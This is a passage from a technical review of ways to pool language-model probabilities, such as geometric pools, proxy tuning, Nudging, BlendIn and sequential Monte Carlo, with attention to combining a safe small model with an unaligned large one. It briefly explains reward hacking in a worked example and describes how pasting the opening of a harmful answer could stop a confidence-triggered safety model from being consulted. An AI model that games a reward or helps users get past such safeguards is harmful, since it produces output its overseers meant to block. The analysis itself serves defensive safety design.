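Pushing a pooled forecast further from even odds is called extremising. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, developed an aggregator with one adjustable parameter, which leaves little room for overfitting, and tested it on forecasts from more than 1,300 experts. Neyman reports good results from weights that summed to 2 however many forecasters there were. By the formula above, 100 forecasters with the same one-ninth share would need a sum of 12, so a constant 2 suggests that private evidence overlaps more in larger groups. Turner (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, reports that correcting each forecast for miscalibration and then averaging the log-odds improved the Brier score, a measure of squared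 error, by 26.7% over simple averaging. Satopää (2014) criticises extremising as an ad hoc repair to an average based on the wrong model of how forecasters differ, and starts instead from differences in what they know.

Language models have less private evidence than forecasters, because they learn from much of the same text. Giving S and L a weight of one each would therefore count much of their evidence twice, as in the earlier example where both had learned from the same guidelines.

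A large weight on a reward similarly amplifies the reward's mistakes. Suppose a language model gives a good answer a probability of 0.5, a mediocre one 0.499 and a bad one 0.001. The reward is 1 for the good answer, 0 for the mediocre one and, by mistake, 2 for the bad one. With α = 1, the pool picks the bad answer 0.4% of the time when β is 1, 23% when β is 5, and 98% when β is 10. Researchers call this reward hacking. Raising α to 2 squares the language model's probabilities and, with β still at 10, lowers the bad answer's share to 8%. In the ScienceQA test, the fitted α was likewise larger when the reward was moderately accurate than when it was very accurate.

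Selecting from a sample also limits the damage. An answer with a probability of 0.001 appears among 200 samples 18% of the time, so the pool cannot select it more often than that, whatever the weights. The same limit applies to good answers, so if L generates the samples and none of them is a refusal, no weight on S can make the pool select one.

### Error and disagreement

In 1997, Heskes, in *Selecting weighting factors in logarithmic opinion pools*, gave a formula for how much a geometric pool gains from its members' disagreement. Let Q be the true distribution, and measure each model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from Q. Writing out the logarithm of the pool gives

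KL(Q‖P) = w·KL(Q‖S) + (1−w)·KL(Q‖L) + log Z,

where Z is the pool's normaliser. Since Z is at most 1, the pool's error never exceeds the average error of its members. Heskes calls −log Z the ambiguity. In the running example, with S = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and L = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), suppose the truth is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The errors are 0.227 for S and 0.347 for L, which average 0.287. Subtracting the ambiguity of 0.282 leaves an error of 0.005 for the equal-weight pool.

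A small Z weakened the earlier limit on harmful output, but in Heskes's formula it lowers the pool's error relative to the members' average error. The two results are compatible because that average usually rises as the models move further apart. The formula also requires a true distribution, which exists for the next word of a text but perhaps not for whether to refuse.

To choose the weights, Heskes replaces the ambiguity with an approximation that is quadratic in the weights and accurate when the models are similar. For two models, the best weight for S then has a simple form:

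w ≈ 1/2 + (KL(Q‖L) − KL(Q‖S)) / (KL(S‖L) + KL(L‖S)).

The formula starts with equal weights and shifts some weight to the more accurate model. The shift is smaller the more the models disagree. In the example, w is 0.5 + 0.119/2.104, or about 0.56, which matches the exact optimum to two decimal places. If the difference in error is more than half the disagreement, the worse model gets a negative weight, as in contrastive decoding.

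Heskes rules out negative weights, mainly to make the weights easier to interpret and to prevent overfitting. Even then, the best weights for a large group usually include many zeros and can depend too heavily on uncertain estimates of each member's error. Heskes therefore varies those estimates within their margin of error about 20 times, finds the best weights each time, and averages the results. Wang and colleagues' pool has only two or four weights, which can probably be estimated reasonably well from 200 examples. Fitting a weight for every token position would take far more data, so methods that change the weights during generation use a formula instead.

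### Matching the size of the change

In *On Giant's Shoulders* (2024), Fan, Lu and colleagues adjust α, the exponent on S(x)/S₀(x) in proxy tuning, at every token. They assume that tuning would move the large model as far as it moved the small one. So at each step they search for the α that makes the divergence between the combination and L as close as possible to the divergence between S and S₀, measuring each divergence in both directions. This α is usually between 0 and 2.

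In the experiments, 7B Llama 2 models trained on separate tasks steered the 13B base model. The table shows average scores across five tests, which cover maths, truthfulness, factual recall, summarising and general knowledge.

| | Steered by 1.1B models | Steered by 7B models |
|---|---|---|
| 13B base model alone | 29.9 | 29.9 |
| Small tuned models alone | 25.3 | 44.1 |
| Proxy tuning, α = 1 | 31.7 | 44.4 |
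| α changed at every token | 34.9 | 46.1 |
| 13B model tuned directly | 47.8 | 47.8 |

Fan and colleagues report that their method closed 96.4% of the gap to direct tuning, but this figure is the method's score (46.1) divided by the directly tuned model's score (47.8). Measured from the base model's score, the method closed 90% of the gap, and the small tuned models alone closed 80%. The improvement is still considerable, because by the measure used earlier for proxy tuning, changing α kept 54% of the advantage of size, compared with 8% when α was fixed at 1.

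With the 1.1B models, changing α mostly reduced the harm done by a weak guide. On MMLU, the general-knowledge test, proxy tuning lowered the base model's score from 51.3 to 39.9, and the new rule raised it to 48.3. On TruthfulQA, proxy tuning lowered the score from 46.1 to 31.5, and the new rule raised it to 37.1. L scored highest on both tests when left alone. In another experiment, four 7B specialists steered the 13B model together. The combination scored 51.3 on MMLU, which none of the specialists had been trained for, but the base model scored the same on its own.

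The assumption of equal change can help or hurt. Suppose tuning raised the small model's odds of refusing a dangerous request from 1:1 to 9:1, while L complies 99 times in 100. With α = 1, the combination refuses 8% of the time. Because this changes L much less than tuning changed the small model, the rule raises α to about 1.5, and the combination refuses 22% of the time. But the rule also raises α when L is confident for a good reason. In the earlier example, where S had learned to answer "I don't know" and L gave the correct date high probability, proxy tuning declined to answer 45% of the time. Matching the size of the change raises this to about 62%.

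### Fitting the prompt

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Low-Resource Language Adaptation via Multi-Source Dynamic Logit Fusion*, reverse the usual division of labour. In their method, TriMix, the large model L has been tuned to follow instructions, and the small model C has had extra pretraining in a language that L handles badly, such as Tibetan or Uyghur. With C₀ as the small base model, the rule is

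P(x) ∝ L(x)^α · C(x)^β · C₀(x)^(1−α−β).

The weights always sum to one, and proxy tuning is the case where α and β are both 1. Zhang and colleagues try six values for each weight, from 0.1 to 1, and choose a pair for each task using 50 unlabelled examples. One version picks the pair with the lowest perplexity on the prompts, meaning it predicts their text best. Another picks the pair that makes the combination's first-token prediction most certain. The table gives average scores in four languages for a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model combined with larger ones. C alone scored 30.7.

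| | L has 3B | L has 7B | L has 14B | Average α, β with 3B | Weight of C₀ with 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L alone | 24.8 | 30.6 | 34.4 | – | – |
| Proxy tuning | 28.5 | 30.0 | 33.9 | 1.00, 1.00 | −1.00 |
| TriMix, most certain | 27.4 | 31.2 | 34.1 | 0.95, 0.61 | −0.56 |
| TriMix, lowest perplexity | 31.1 | 33.0 | 36.1 | 0.11, 0.91 | −0.02 |
| Best weights on the test itself | 33.6 | – | – | 0.33, 0.74 | −0.07 |

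The best weights subtract almost nothing, so the result is close to an ordinary geometric pool of L and C. Proxy tuning did worse than the better of the two models at every size. Zhang and colleagues think this is because L models the language poorly and, at a weight of one, overwhelms C's contribution. They also measured how far each model had moved from C₀. For code, a coding specialist and a larger instruction-tuned model had moved about equally far (0.142 and 0.140). For Kazakh, L had moved about twice as far as C (2.23 against 1.08). They suggest giving more weight to the model that moved less, which for Kazakh was C.

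Of the two ways of choosing weights, only perplexity depends on whether the combination is right. Raising α and β together sharpens the output, so choosing by certainty favours large weights even when the combination is certain of the wrong token. Perplexity is a form of logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises confident errors, so the perplexity version of TriMix is close to Heskes's method, except that it measures the loss on the prompt instead of the answer. Using the prompt works for a language because a model that predicts Uyghur questions well probably writes Uyghur well too. It would be of little use for safety, because how well a model predicts the wording of a dangerous request does not show how well it would respond.

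### Handing over when the large model is uncertain

The simplest changing weight is always either zero or one. In *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024), the large base model writes until the probability of its most likely next token falls below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4. The small aligned model then supplies one word, and the large model continues. S's weight is therefore one where the large model is uncertain and zero everywhere else.

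Fei and colleagues compared base models with their aligned versions and looked for positions where the aligned model's first choice was not among the base model's top three. A threshold of 0.5 caught more than 80% of these positions, although only 11% of all positions fell below it. Small and large aligned models tended to agree at these positions. For Llama 2 on maths problems, the large model's first choice was among the small model's top three 83% of the time, but for OLMo only 38%. The table gives average accuracy on 11 tests without worked examples.

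| | Llama 2 (70B and 7B) | Gemma 2 (27B and 2B) | OLMo (7B and 1B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large base model | 33.8 | 12.4 | 28.9 |
| Small aligned model | 42.5 | 55.7 | 31.3 |
| Nudging | 57.9 | 70.3 | 40.8 |
| Large aligned model | 56.7 | 74.4 | 39.2 |

Nudging kept 78% of the advantage of size for Gemma and more than 100% for the other two families. On smaller samples of the same tests, it beat proxy tuning by 5 to 10 points in each family, and it also beat averaging the two models' probabilities. S usually supplied about a tenth of the tokens, mostly formatting and phrases such as "let's", which prompted L to reason step by step. When the task was to join the last letters of several words, the two Gemma models solved 6.7% and 4.7% of the problems alone and 86% together. Nudging also made the base models' answers safer, as rated by GPT-4o. The two models don't need a common vocabulary, so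 Fei and colleagues could use the 7B Llama 2 chat model to nudge Gemma, which raised Gemma's maths score from 6.7% to 65.3%.

Switching between the models works well here because much of what the base models lacked was a way to begin and organise an answer. But L's uncertainty is a poor measure of danger. If L gives a harmful continuation a probability of 0.6, the program doesn't use S. If L gives the right answer to a difficult factual question a probability of only 0.35, the program uses S, although S is probably less reliable on such questions.

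Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *To Intervene or Not*, tested nine newer models in various pairs on six benchmarks and found that Nudging often made the base model worse. Qwen guides failed on every benchmark when the base model was also a Qwen model, and had mixed results with base models from other families. Llama and Gemma guides did about as well across families as within their own. On maths, truthfulness and safety prompts, pairs whose guide intervened more often scored significantly lower. In one example, the guide wrote a plus sign where the problem needed a minus. The error left the base model uncertain at later steps, so the guide intervened again and ended up supplying 28% of the tokens in a wrong solution, compared with the 12% that a reliable guide supplied in a correct one.

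Hard problems could lead to both interventions and errors, so the correlation alone does not prove that one causes the other. Gan and colleagues also tried ignoring the guide once it had supplied 15% of the tokens. This lowered the maths scores of all four pairs tested, for example from 0.54 to 0.46 when Qwen guided Gemma, which suggests that bad interventions are a bigger problem than frequent ones.

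Their own method, BlendIn, uses a linear pool at uncertain positions instead of a switch. If b is the base model's highest probability and g is the guide's, the guide's weight is

g/(b + g) + 0.1 × (the base model's probability for the guide's first choice),

with a maximum of 1. The program takes the most probable token in the pool. On the full test sets, this made little difference.

| Guide and base model | Test | Tokens from the guide | Nudging | BlendIn |
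|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen guiding Llama | GSM8K | 22.4% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Qwen guiding Llama | TruthfulQA | 31.5% | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Qwen guiding Llama | XSTest (safety) | 35.3% | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Llama guiding Gemma | GSM8K | 10.0% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Llama guiding Gemma | XSTest (safety) | 22.9% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The margin of error on XSTest for Qwen and Llama is 0.06, three times the improvement. The paper's headline gain of up to 50% is a rise in score from 0.10 to 0.15 on a sample of 100 prompts. Its figures are also inconsistent: for Qwen and Llama on GSM8K, the default version scores 0.12 in a separate test of settings instead of 0.29.

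The formula explains why the two methods are so similar. BlendIn operates only when b is below 0.4. When g is also above about 0.63, the guide's first choice always has the highest probability in the blend, so BlendIn picks the same token as a plain switch. It can pick a different token only when the guide is less confident, so it cannot correct the guide's confident mistakes. The weight measures confidence, which is evidence of reliability only if the guide is calibrated.

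### Changing weights and the axioms

A single linear pool cannot give S more weight on some tokens and L more weight on others without breaking eventwise independence or the requirement that probabilities sum to one. BlendIn uses the same weight for every token at a given step, so its probabilities sum to one. But that weight depends on how each model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary, which still violates eventwise independence, and marginalisation with it. Suppose L gives probabilities of 0.3 each to three ways of beginning a refusal and 0.1 to complying. Refusing has a total probability of 0.9, but no single token reaches the threshold of 0.4, so both Nudging and BlendIn bring in S. If the three openings were merged into one outcome before applying the rule, L would be used alone.

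External Bayesianity allows weights to change only in certain ways. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) worked out which pooling formulas have the property. *Conditionally externally Bayesian pooling operators in chain graphs* (Faria and Smith, 1997) restates the main case, in which the weights must sum to one but can be negative. Suppose there are two models, S and L, and common evidence changes S's weight from w to v. Pooling after the update then differs from pooling before it by a factor of (S(x)/L(x))^(v−w). Unless S and L are identical, this factor is the same for every token only if v = w. The weights can therefore depend on the models' opinions only through features that common evidence leaves unchanged.

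A model's confidence changes with common evidence. Suppose S chooses the token whenever L's highest probability is below 0.4. If L gives three tokens 0.38, 0.32 and 0.30, and S strongly prefers the second, S supplies the second token. If a programmer removes the third token before the models are combined, L's probabilities become 0.54 and 0.46, and L supplies the first token instead. Fixed positive weights on the logits avoid this problem, as shown earlier. Fan and colleagues use weights that sum to one at every step, but the divergences they match also change with common evidence.

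By contrast, common evidence multiplies S(x) and S₀(x) by the same likelihood, so the ratio S(x)/S₀(x) changes by the same factor for every x. The gap between the largest and smallest values of log(S(x)/S₀(x)) therefore stays the same, at 2.9 in the running example. A program could increase α where this gap is large and remain externally Bayesian, but a meaningless ratio between two tiny probabilities could then determine the weight.

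Faria and Smith offer another way to vary the weights, in which the variables have an agreed causal order and each expert's weight on a variable can depend on the values of earlier ones. They respond to Lindley's criticism that fixing the weights in advance seems perverse when experts differ in what they are good at. Each variable's pool is still externally Bayesian, provided the evidence does not change the agreed structure. In a text, the earlier variables are the tokens already written, so a program could give S more weight after a question about weapons and L more after a question about history.

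Weights that change at every token can do better than any fixed weight. On the earlier pair of prompts, about a date and a dangerous request, an equal-weight geometric pool was right 91% of the time. A switch that uses L only when L's top probability is above 0.6 would be right 99% of the time on both. It would use L for the date, which L gives a probability of 0.99, and the small model for the request, on which L is evenly split. With the usual threshold of 0.4, the switch would use L for the request too, and the combination would decline only half the time.

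The same dependence on L's confidence gives users a way to bypass S. Pasting in the opening of a harmful answer may make L confident about the continuation, and a program that consults S only when L is uncertain would then stop consulting S. Dietrich and List defended external Bayesianity as protection against people who control when information arrives, and the person writing the prompt has that control here. With a fixed weight, the pasted text could still change both models' probabilities, but S would keep its influence at every token.

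## Pooling token by token and pooling whole texts

Most of the methods described so far combine the models' next-token distributions, but the arguments for their formulas are mostly about whole texts. A reward scores a finished response, and the target of emulated fine-tuning is a distribution over whole responses, which token-by-token sampling only approximates. String-level pooling applies a rule to the models' probabilities for whole texts, while token-level pooling applies it to their next-token probabilities at each step. The same rule can give quite different results at the two levels.

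To get a next-token probability from a distribution over whole texts, you condition on the text so far, which removes every text that begins differently, and then add up the probabilities of the remaining texts that continue with that token. In a geometric pool, you can condition before or after pooling, because the text so far only rules texts out. But geometric pools violate marginalisation, which means that adding up before pooling gives a different answer from adding up afterwards. In a linear pool, the order matters for conditioning but not for adding up. As explained earlier, only a dictatorship preserves unanimity and avoids both problems.

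### A two-token example

Suppose S and L both start with *a* with probability 0.6 and *b* with probability 0.4. After *a*, S gives *x* probability 0.9 and *y* 0.1, while L gives *x* 0.1 and *y* 0.9. After *b*, both models give *x* and *y* equal probability. The table shows the equal-weight geometric pool computed token by token and over whole texts.

| Text | S | L | Token-level pool | String-level pool |
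|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ax* | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| *ay* | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| *bx* | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| *by* | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

The token-level pool opens with *a* 60% of the time, because both models do. The string-level pool assigns a weight of 0.18, the square root of 0.54 × 0.06, to each text that starts with *a*, and 0.20 to each of the others. Dividing these weights by their total, 0.76, gives the last column, so the string-level pool opens with *a* only about 47% of the time.

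In general, the string-level probability of an opening includes a factor for what follows it:

P(a) ∝ S(a)^w · L(a)^(1−w) · Z_a, where Z_a = Σ S(y|a)^w · L(y|a)^(1−w), with the sum running over all continuations y.

Here Z_a is 0.6 and Z_b is 1. As shown earlier, −log Z is the smallest average divergence any distribution can have to the two models, so this factor penalises openings after which the models' predictions differ. A token-level pool loses the factor because it rescales at every step. It favours an opening that is likely under both models, however much their predictions differ about what comes next.

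The discrepancy can grow with length. If the normaliser is 0.95 at each of 200 tokens after one opening and 0.96 after another, the string-level pool favours the second opening by an extra factor of about eight.

Other methods that rescale at every step have the same problem. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) considers a model that writes three binary digits at random, and a program that allows only sequences with exactly one 1. The three valid sequences should be equally likely. But the program picks 0 or 1 as the first digit with equal probability, and only one valid sequence starts with 1, so 100 comes up half the time and 010 and 001 a quarter of the time each. Changing the sampling temperature is another example. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) proves that no token-level temperature is equivalent to raising whole-text probabilities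 to a power, unless the normalisers are the same after every possible opening.

Token-level pooling also depends on the order in which the models write the tokens. If the models in the example wrote the last token first, the token-level pool would choose *a* 47% of the time instead of 60%, even though the models' probabilities for whole texts would be the same. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (Pennock and Wellman, 2013) proves a similar result for networks of related events. Essentially no rule can pool each conditional table separately and still depend only on the members' joint distributions.

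Violating marginalisation can be reasonable. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) describes a man who asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. An odd answer about extraterrestrials gives him reason to distrust that professor's answer about the address, but a rule that satisfies marginalisation with fixed weights must ignore it. In the two-token example, the disagreement over *x* and *y* is likewise a reason to be wary of *a*, and only string-level pooling takes it into account. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes a broader objection by Lindley and by Genest and Zidek, that a pooled distribution is nobody's belief and need not behave like one.

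### What disputed continuations mean for safety

Suppose the prompt is a dangerous request. Let *a* be an opening such as "Here is what you need to know", which S usually follows with safety advice (*x*) and L with harmful instructions (*y*). Let *b* be a refusal that both models word in the same ways. S gives harmful instructions 6% of the time and L 54%. The token-level geometric pool gives them 30% of the time, the same rate as averaging the two models' probabilities. The string-level pool gives them 24% of the time.

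The earlier limit on harmful output, S(H)^w · L(H)^(1−w) / Z, is 0.18/0.76 in this example, or 24%. The token-level pool exceeds it because the limit was derived for a single rescaling, and this pool rescales at every token. To get a limit for a token-level pool, we replace Z with the smallest product of the normalisers at each token along any harmful text. That product is 0.6 here, which raises the limit to 30%. Over hundreds of tokens, the product could be so small that the limit is useless.

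String-level pooling is not always safer, though, because the models may agree on a harmful continuation. Suppose instead that *a* is a refusal, which the two models word differently, and *b* is agreement to help, after which both write the same harmful instructions. With the same numbers, the token-level pool complies 40% of the time and the string-level pool 53%.

String-level pooling also favours short answers. If the normaliser is 0.95 at every token, the normalisers multiply to 0.36 over a 20-token refusal and to about 0.0000002 over a 300-token answer. The string-level pool would therefore favour the refusal by an extra factor of more than a million, even if the request were harmless. Differences in style between S and L could easily make the normalisers this low, so exact string-level pooling might produce a model that hardly ever gives a long answer. Wang and colleagues' sharpened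 pool reduces this effect by averaging each model's score over the tokens of an answer, but that is a different rule from the geometric pool.

### Averaging whole texts

A linear pool of whole texts is easy to sample from, since the program can pick one model at random and let it write everything. To get the same result token by token, the program would have to change the weights as it went along. Let c be the text so far. Dividing the pooled probability of c followed by x by the pooled probability of c gives

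P(x|c) = v·S(x|c) + (1−v)·L(x|c), where v = w·S(c) / (w·S(c) + (1−w)·L(c)).

The weight v is the probability that S wrote the text so far, given that S was chosen with probability w. As each token is added, weight shifts towards the model that has predicted the text better, as Raiffa's theorem requires. If S gave each token a probability of 0.5 and L gave each 0.4, weights that start equal become about 0.90 for S and 0.10 for L after ten tokens, and 0.99 and 0.01 after twenty. A program that keeps the weights at one half is therefore not sampling from a linear pool of texts.

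Some methods set the weights based on the text. *Evidence-Aligned Local Composition of Discrete Experts for Sequence Restoration* (2026) describes one, DEMix routing, which computes a posterior over the experts from the data. In the paper's own experiments on restoring byte sequences, accuracy was 61.8% with a single set of weights for the whole sequence and 66.0% with weights based on local evidence.

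Which kind of averaging is safer depends on the kind of harm. Suppose one harmful sentence is enough to spoil a response of 50 sentences, and each sentence is harmful with probability 0.05 if L writes it and 0 if S does. L spoils 92% of its responses, so a linear pool of texts spoils 46%. Choosing between the models afresh at every sentence spoils 72%, because L writes some of nearly every response. Now suppose the harm needs ten steps in a row that L always takes and S never does. The linear pool of texts completes them half the time, while choosing afresh at every step completes them only about once in a thousand times.

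### Generalised means and their divergences

Chan and colleagues put the linear and geometric pools into one family of rules for whole texts:

P(x) ∝ (w·S(x)^τ + (1−w)·L(x)^τ)^(1/τ).

The formula is the linear pool at τ = 1 and approaches the geometric pool as τ approaches 0. When τ is very negative, the result is close to the smaller of the two probabilities, and when τ is very large, it is close to the larger. The table shows the results of five of these rules for the running example, with S = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), L = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and equal weights.

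| τ | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −∞ | Minimum | (0.25, 0.50, 0.25) |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | (0.30, 0.41, 0.29) |
| 0 | Geometric mean | (0.35, 0.32, 0.32) |
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | (0.40, 0.25, 0.35) |
| ∞ | Maximum | (0.44, 0.19, 0.38) |

Lowering τ moves probability towards the second token, to which neither model gives a high or a very low probability. Chan and colleagues call rules with low τ consensus-seeking and rules with high τ coverage-seeking. The minimum is the most consensus-seeking rule, and before rescaling it never gives a text more probability than S does.

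Each rule is the best compromise under its own measure of distance. With α = 1 − τ, the generalised mean minimises the weighted average of the α-divergences to the members, where

D(P‖S) = (1 − Σ P(x)^α · S(x)^(1−α)) / (α·(1 − α)).

When α approaches 0 or 1, this becomes one of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences behind the linear and geometric pools. Koliander and colleagues had proved the same result for continuous distributions in 2022. They also report that in target tracking, where several sensors follow one object, geometric pooling is more vulnerable to a sensor missing the object and linear pooling to false alarms, with rules that set τ between 0 and 1 falling in between. An S that gives a good answer low probability is like a sensor that misses the object, and a harmful answer to which only L gives high probability is like a false alarm.

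### Sequential Monte Carlo

Calculating a string-level pool exactly would mean adding up every possible text. Chan and colleagues approximate it with sequential Monte Carlo, which builds many partial texts in parallel. Each partial text is a "particle" and has a weight. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) divides the procedure into three operations, which the program repeats until every text is finished:

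1. Extend: each particle draws its next token from a proposal distribution.
2. Reweight: the program multiplies each particle's weight by the target's score for that token, divided by the token's probability under the proposal.
3. Resample: if a few particles hold most of the weight, the program draws a new set in proportion to the weights. This duplicates promising texts and drops others, and all the weights become equal again.

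The target's score comes from applying the pooling rule to the two models' probabilities for the partial text. Chan and colleagues prove that the token-level pool is the best proposal for any single step. For a geometric pool, the reweighting factor for this proposal is the normaliser that token-level pooling discards.

In the two-token example, about 600 of 1,000 particles open with *a* and 400 with *b*, all with a weight of 1. At the second token, the weights of the particles that opened with *a* are multiplied by 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, and the others by 1. The total weights become 360 and 400, so *a* has 360/760, or 47%, of the weight, as in the exact string-level pool.

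To decide when to resample, the program computes the effective sample size, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 938. Chan and colleagues resample when it falls below 90% of the number of particles, so these 1,000 would continue unchanged. Resampling creates duplicates, which make the set less varied. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) describes a common remedy, revising the particles afterwards with random changes that preserve the target distribution.

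The result approaches the exact string-level pool as the number of particles grows. With few particles it can be far off, because the method does not look ahead. A disagreement between the models affects the result only when the particles reach it, and by then the better opening may have no particles left.

### Accuracy and cost

Chan and colleagues adopted sequential Monte Carlo after finding significant differences between token-level and string-level scores for texts that had to fit two prompts at once. Names can cause this problem, since a common first name can be likely under both prompts even if the prompts favour different surnames.

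The main experiments used instruction-tuned Llama (8 billion parameters), Qwen (7 billion) and Phi (14 billion) models. Most of these experiments pooled one model's answers to two different prompts for the same task, using ten particles, 100 questions per task and five random seeds. Accuracy is the share of the final weight on correct answers. The table gives the results in per cent, averaged over the three models.

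| Task | Better prompt alone | Linear pool | Geometric pool | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 25.6 | 24.8 | 28.5 | 29.4 |
| Writing database queries | 42.6 | 41.8 | 44.6 | 44.9 |
| Writing structured data (JSON) | 89.9 | 89.5 | 90.5 | 91.2 |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 57.9 | 50.8 | 62.8 | 61.3 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 69.6 | 65.3 | 67.5 | 68.4 |

The geometric pool, which Chan and colleagues call the product, beat the linear pool in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and task and tied in the other. It beat the better of the two prompts in only eight. The largest gain was for Phi on GSM8K, where the prompts scored 15.4% and 5.3% and the geometric pool scored 33.1%. On MMLU it never beat the better prompt.

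A short proof explains the linear pool's poor results. Its accuracy on whole texts is the weighted average of its members' accuracies, so it cannot exceed that of the better member. Its rate of harmful output is likewise the weighted average of theirs. Chan and colleagues use this ceiling to explain the weak results of two earlier methods, UniTE and GaC, which average probabilities at every token. The proof does not strictly cover these methods, because averaging at every token can produce higher accuracy than either model has alone. Suppose one model always gets the first step of a problem right and the second wrong, and the other does the reverse. Neither ever solves the problem, but averaging their probabilities with equal weights at each step solves it a quarter of the time.

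The ceiling is also a check on the approximation. On database queries, the two Llama prompts scored 36.8% and 36.9%, so an exact linear pool should score about 36.9%. With ten particles, it scored 39.3%. This 2.4-point error is large compared with the geometric pool's 5.0-point gain over the better prompt on the same task.

These comparisons mostly test the choice of rule. Testing the level of pooling requires holding the rule fixed. For Phi on word sorting, geometric pooling scored 26.2% token by token and 28.5% with sequential Monte Carlo, with margins of error of 1.6 and 1.1 points. Accuracy also tended to be higher with closer approximations to the string-level pool for the geometric pool and the minimum, but not for the linear pool or the maximum. On three of the tasks, the minimum scored almost the same without resampling, so most of the benefit must have come from reweighting.

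Combining different models gave similar gains. In all the experiments, pooling seemed to help most when both models were moderately likely to answer the same question correctly, because the pool could then concentrate on the answers they shared. It helped little when one model succeeded and the other failed. An aligned model and an unaligned one are likely to differ in this way on dangerous requests, where the aligned model refuses and the unaligned one complies.

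The method is slow. Llama alone took 0.33 seconds to write a JSON document, and pooling two prompts token by token took 1.93 seconds. Sequential Monte Carlo took 4.62 seconds with ten particles and 19.54 with 75. When the models have different vocabularies, the program has to work byte by byte, which took between 76 and 155 seconds with ten particles.

### Proxy tuning over whole texts

Token-level sampling distorts proxy tuning, L(x)·S(x)/S₀(x), less than it distorts a geometric pool. At the string level, the factor for an opening a is

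Z_a = Σ L(y|a) · S(y|a) / S₀(y|a),

which is the average of the small models' ratio over L's continuations. If L were the same as S₀, the sum would reduce to Σ S(y|a), which is 1 after every opening, and the two levels would agree exactly. The distortion therefore depends on how L's continuations differ from S₀'s.

That difference can matter when the gap in skill is large. Suppose a problem has a hard method and an easy one, and L and S₀ each start with either method half the time. S₀ completes the hard method correctly 10% of the time and L 90%, while both complete the easy one correctly 50% of the time. Tuning S₀ into S made each correct solution five times as likely relative to each wrong one. S therefore starts with the hard method only 32% of the time, because S₀ rarely completes it correctly. Token-level proxy tuning applies the same shift to L, so it also starts with the hard method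 32% of the time, even though L is good at it. The string-level version would start with the hard method 61% of the time and solve 92% of problems, compared with 88% for the token-level version.

The byte-level proxy tuning of Hayase and colleagues still rescales at every step, so it has the same limitation. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) came closer to working with whole texts. The method leaves L's next-token probabilities unchanged. It draws several continuations of a fixed length from L, keeps those with the highest log(S/S₀) for the text so far, extends them and repeats, then returns the finished text with the highest score. If each continuation is a complete response, this means drawing several answers from L and choosing the one with the highest S/S₀.

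The table shows length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow open-ended instructions. The small models, such as the tuned 7B model Zephyr and its untuned version, had win rates of only about 10%.

| Large model | Alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4 | 37.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.0 | 20.1 |

The small models thus improved larger models that were much better than themselves. The search needs only text from L, so it works with commercial models whose probabilities aren't available and with models that have different vocabularies. But it looks for the highest ratio instead of sampling from L·S/S₀, and it stays close to L only because it considers a limited number of continuations. If S/S₀ greatly overrated an answer by accident, the search would choose that answer whenever L produced it.

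Zhou and colleagues argue that the ratio for a partial text is a good guide to the final score, because it tracks the tuned model's expected reward from that point on. But that expected reward is based on the small model's continuations, so the search may also discard the hard method in the example before L has finished it. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) train an extra function to estimate the future value of each partial text and use it to guide the particles. This is a possible remedy, because in proxy tuning the function could estimate the value of L's own continuations.

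### Evidence about harm

The nearest evidence on safety comes from methods that use separate reward models. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) compared ways of steering a Llama model towards helpful and harmless responses without retraining it. When other models scored the results, the method with the best trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness was to draw several complete responses and select one by its helpfulness minus a calibrated penalty for harm. Safe-RLHF, which retrains the model, did better still. One token-level method, ARGS, did worse than a method that trains a separate model to predict the final reward from a partial response. The paper attributes this to ARGS scoring partial responses with a reward model trained on complete ones.

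The paper also found a correlation of 0.73 between GPT's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 0.13 for the specialised scoring models. GPT seems to score both on general quality, so such ratings could hide a trade-off between capability and safety.

None of these experiments pools an aligned small model with an unaligned large one over whole texts and measures harm. Chan and colleagues used only instruction-tuned models of fairly similar size, on tasks with clearly right and wrong answers. They did not test open-ended writing, where the preference for short responses would be easiest to see. Subtracting a model, as proxy tuning does, could also make sequential Monte Carlo less stable. The reweighting factor never exceeds 1 in a geometric pool, but it has no upper limit in proxy tuning, so one particle with a very small probability under S₀ could receive nearly all the weight.

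A safety test would probably also need far more than ten particles. If the token-level pool opens with a refusal 1% of the time, only about 10% of ten-particle runs will include a refusal. In the other 90%, there is no refusal to upweight, even if the exact string-level pool would almost always refuse.

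## Minimum rules and consensus sampling: letting a safer model block an output

A geometric pool of S and L can be much more harmful than S, because its limit on harmful output also depends on how harmful L is. A developer may want a stronger guarantee, that the combination is nearly as safe as its safest member. The minimum rule, the consensus-seeking extreme of the generalised means, gives each output the smaller of the two models' probabilities and rescales:

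P(x) = min(S(x), L(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ min(S(y), L(y)).

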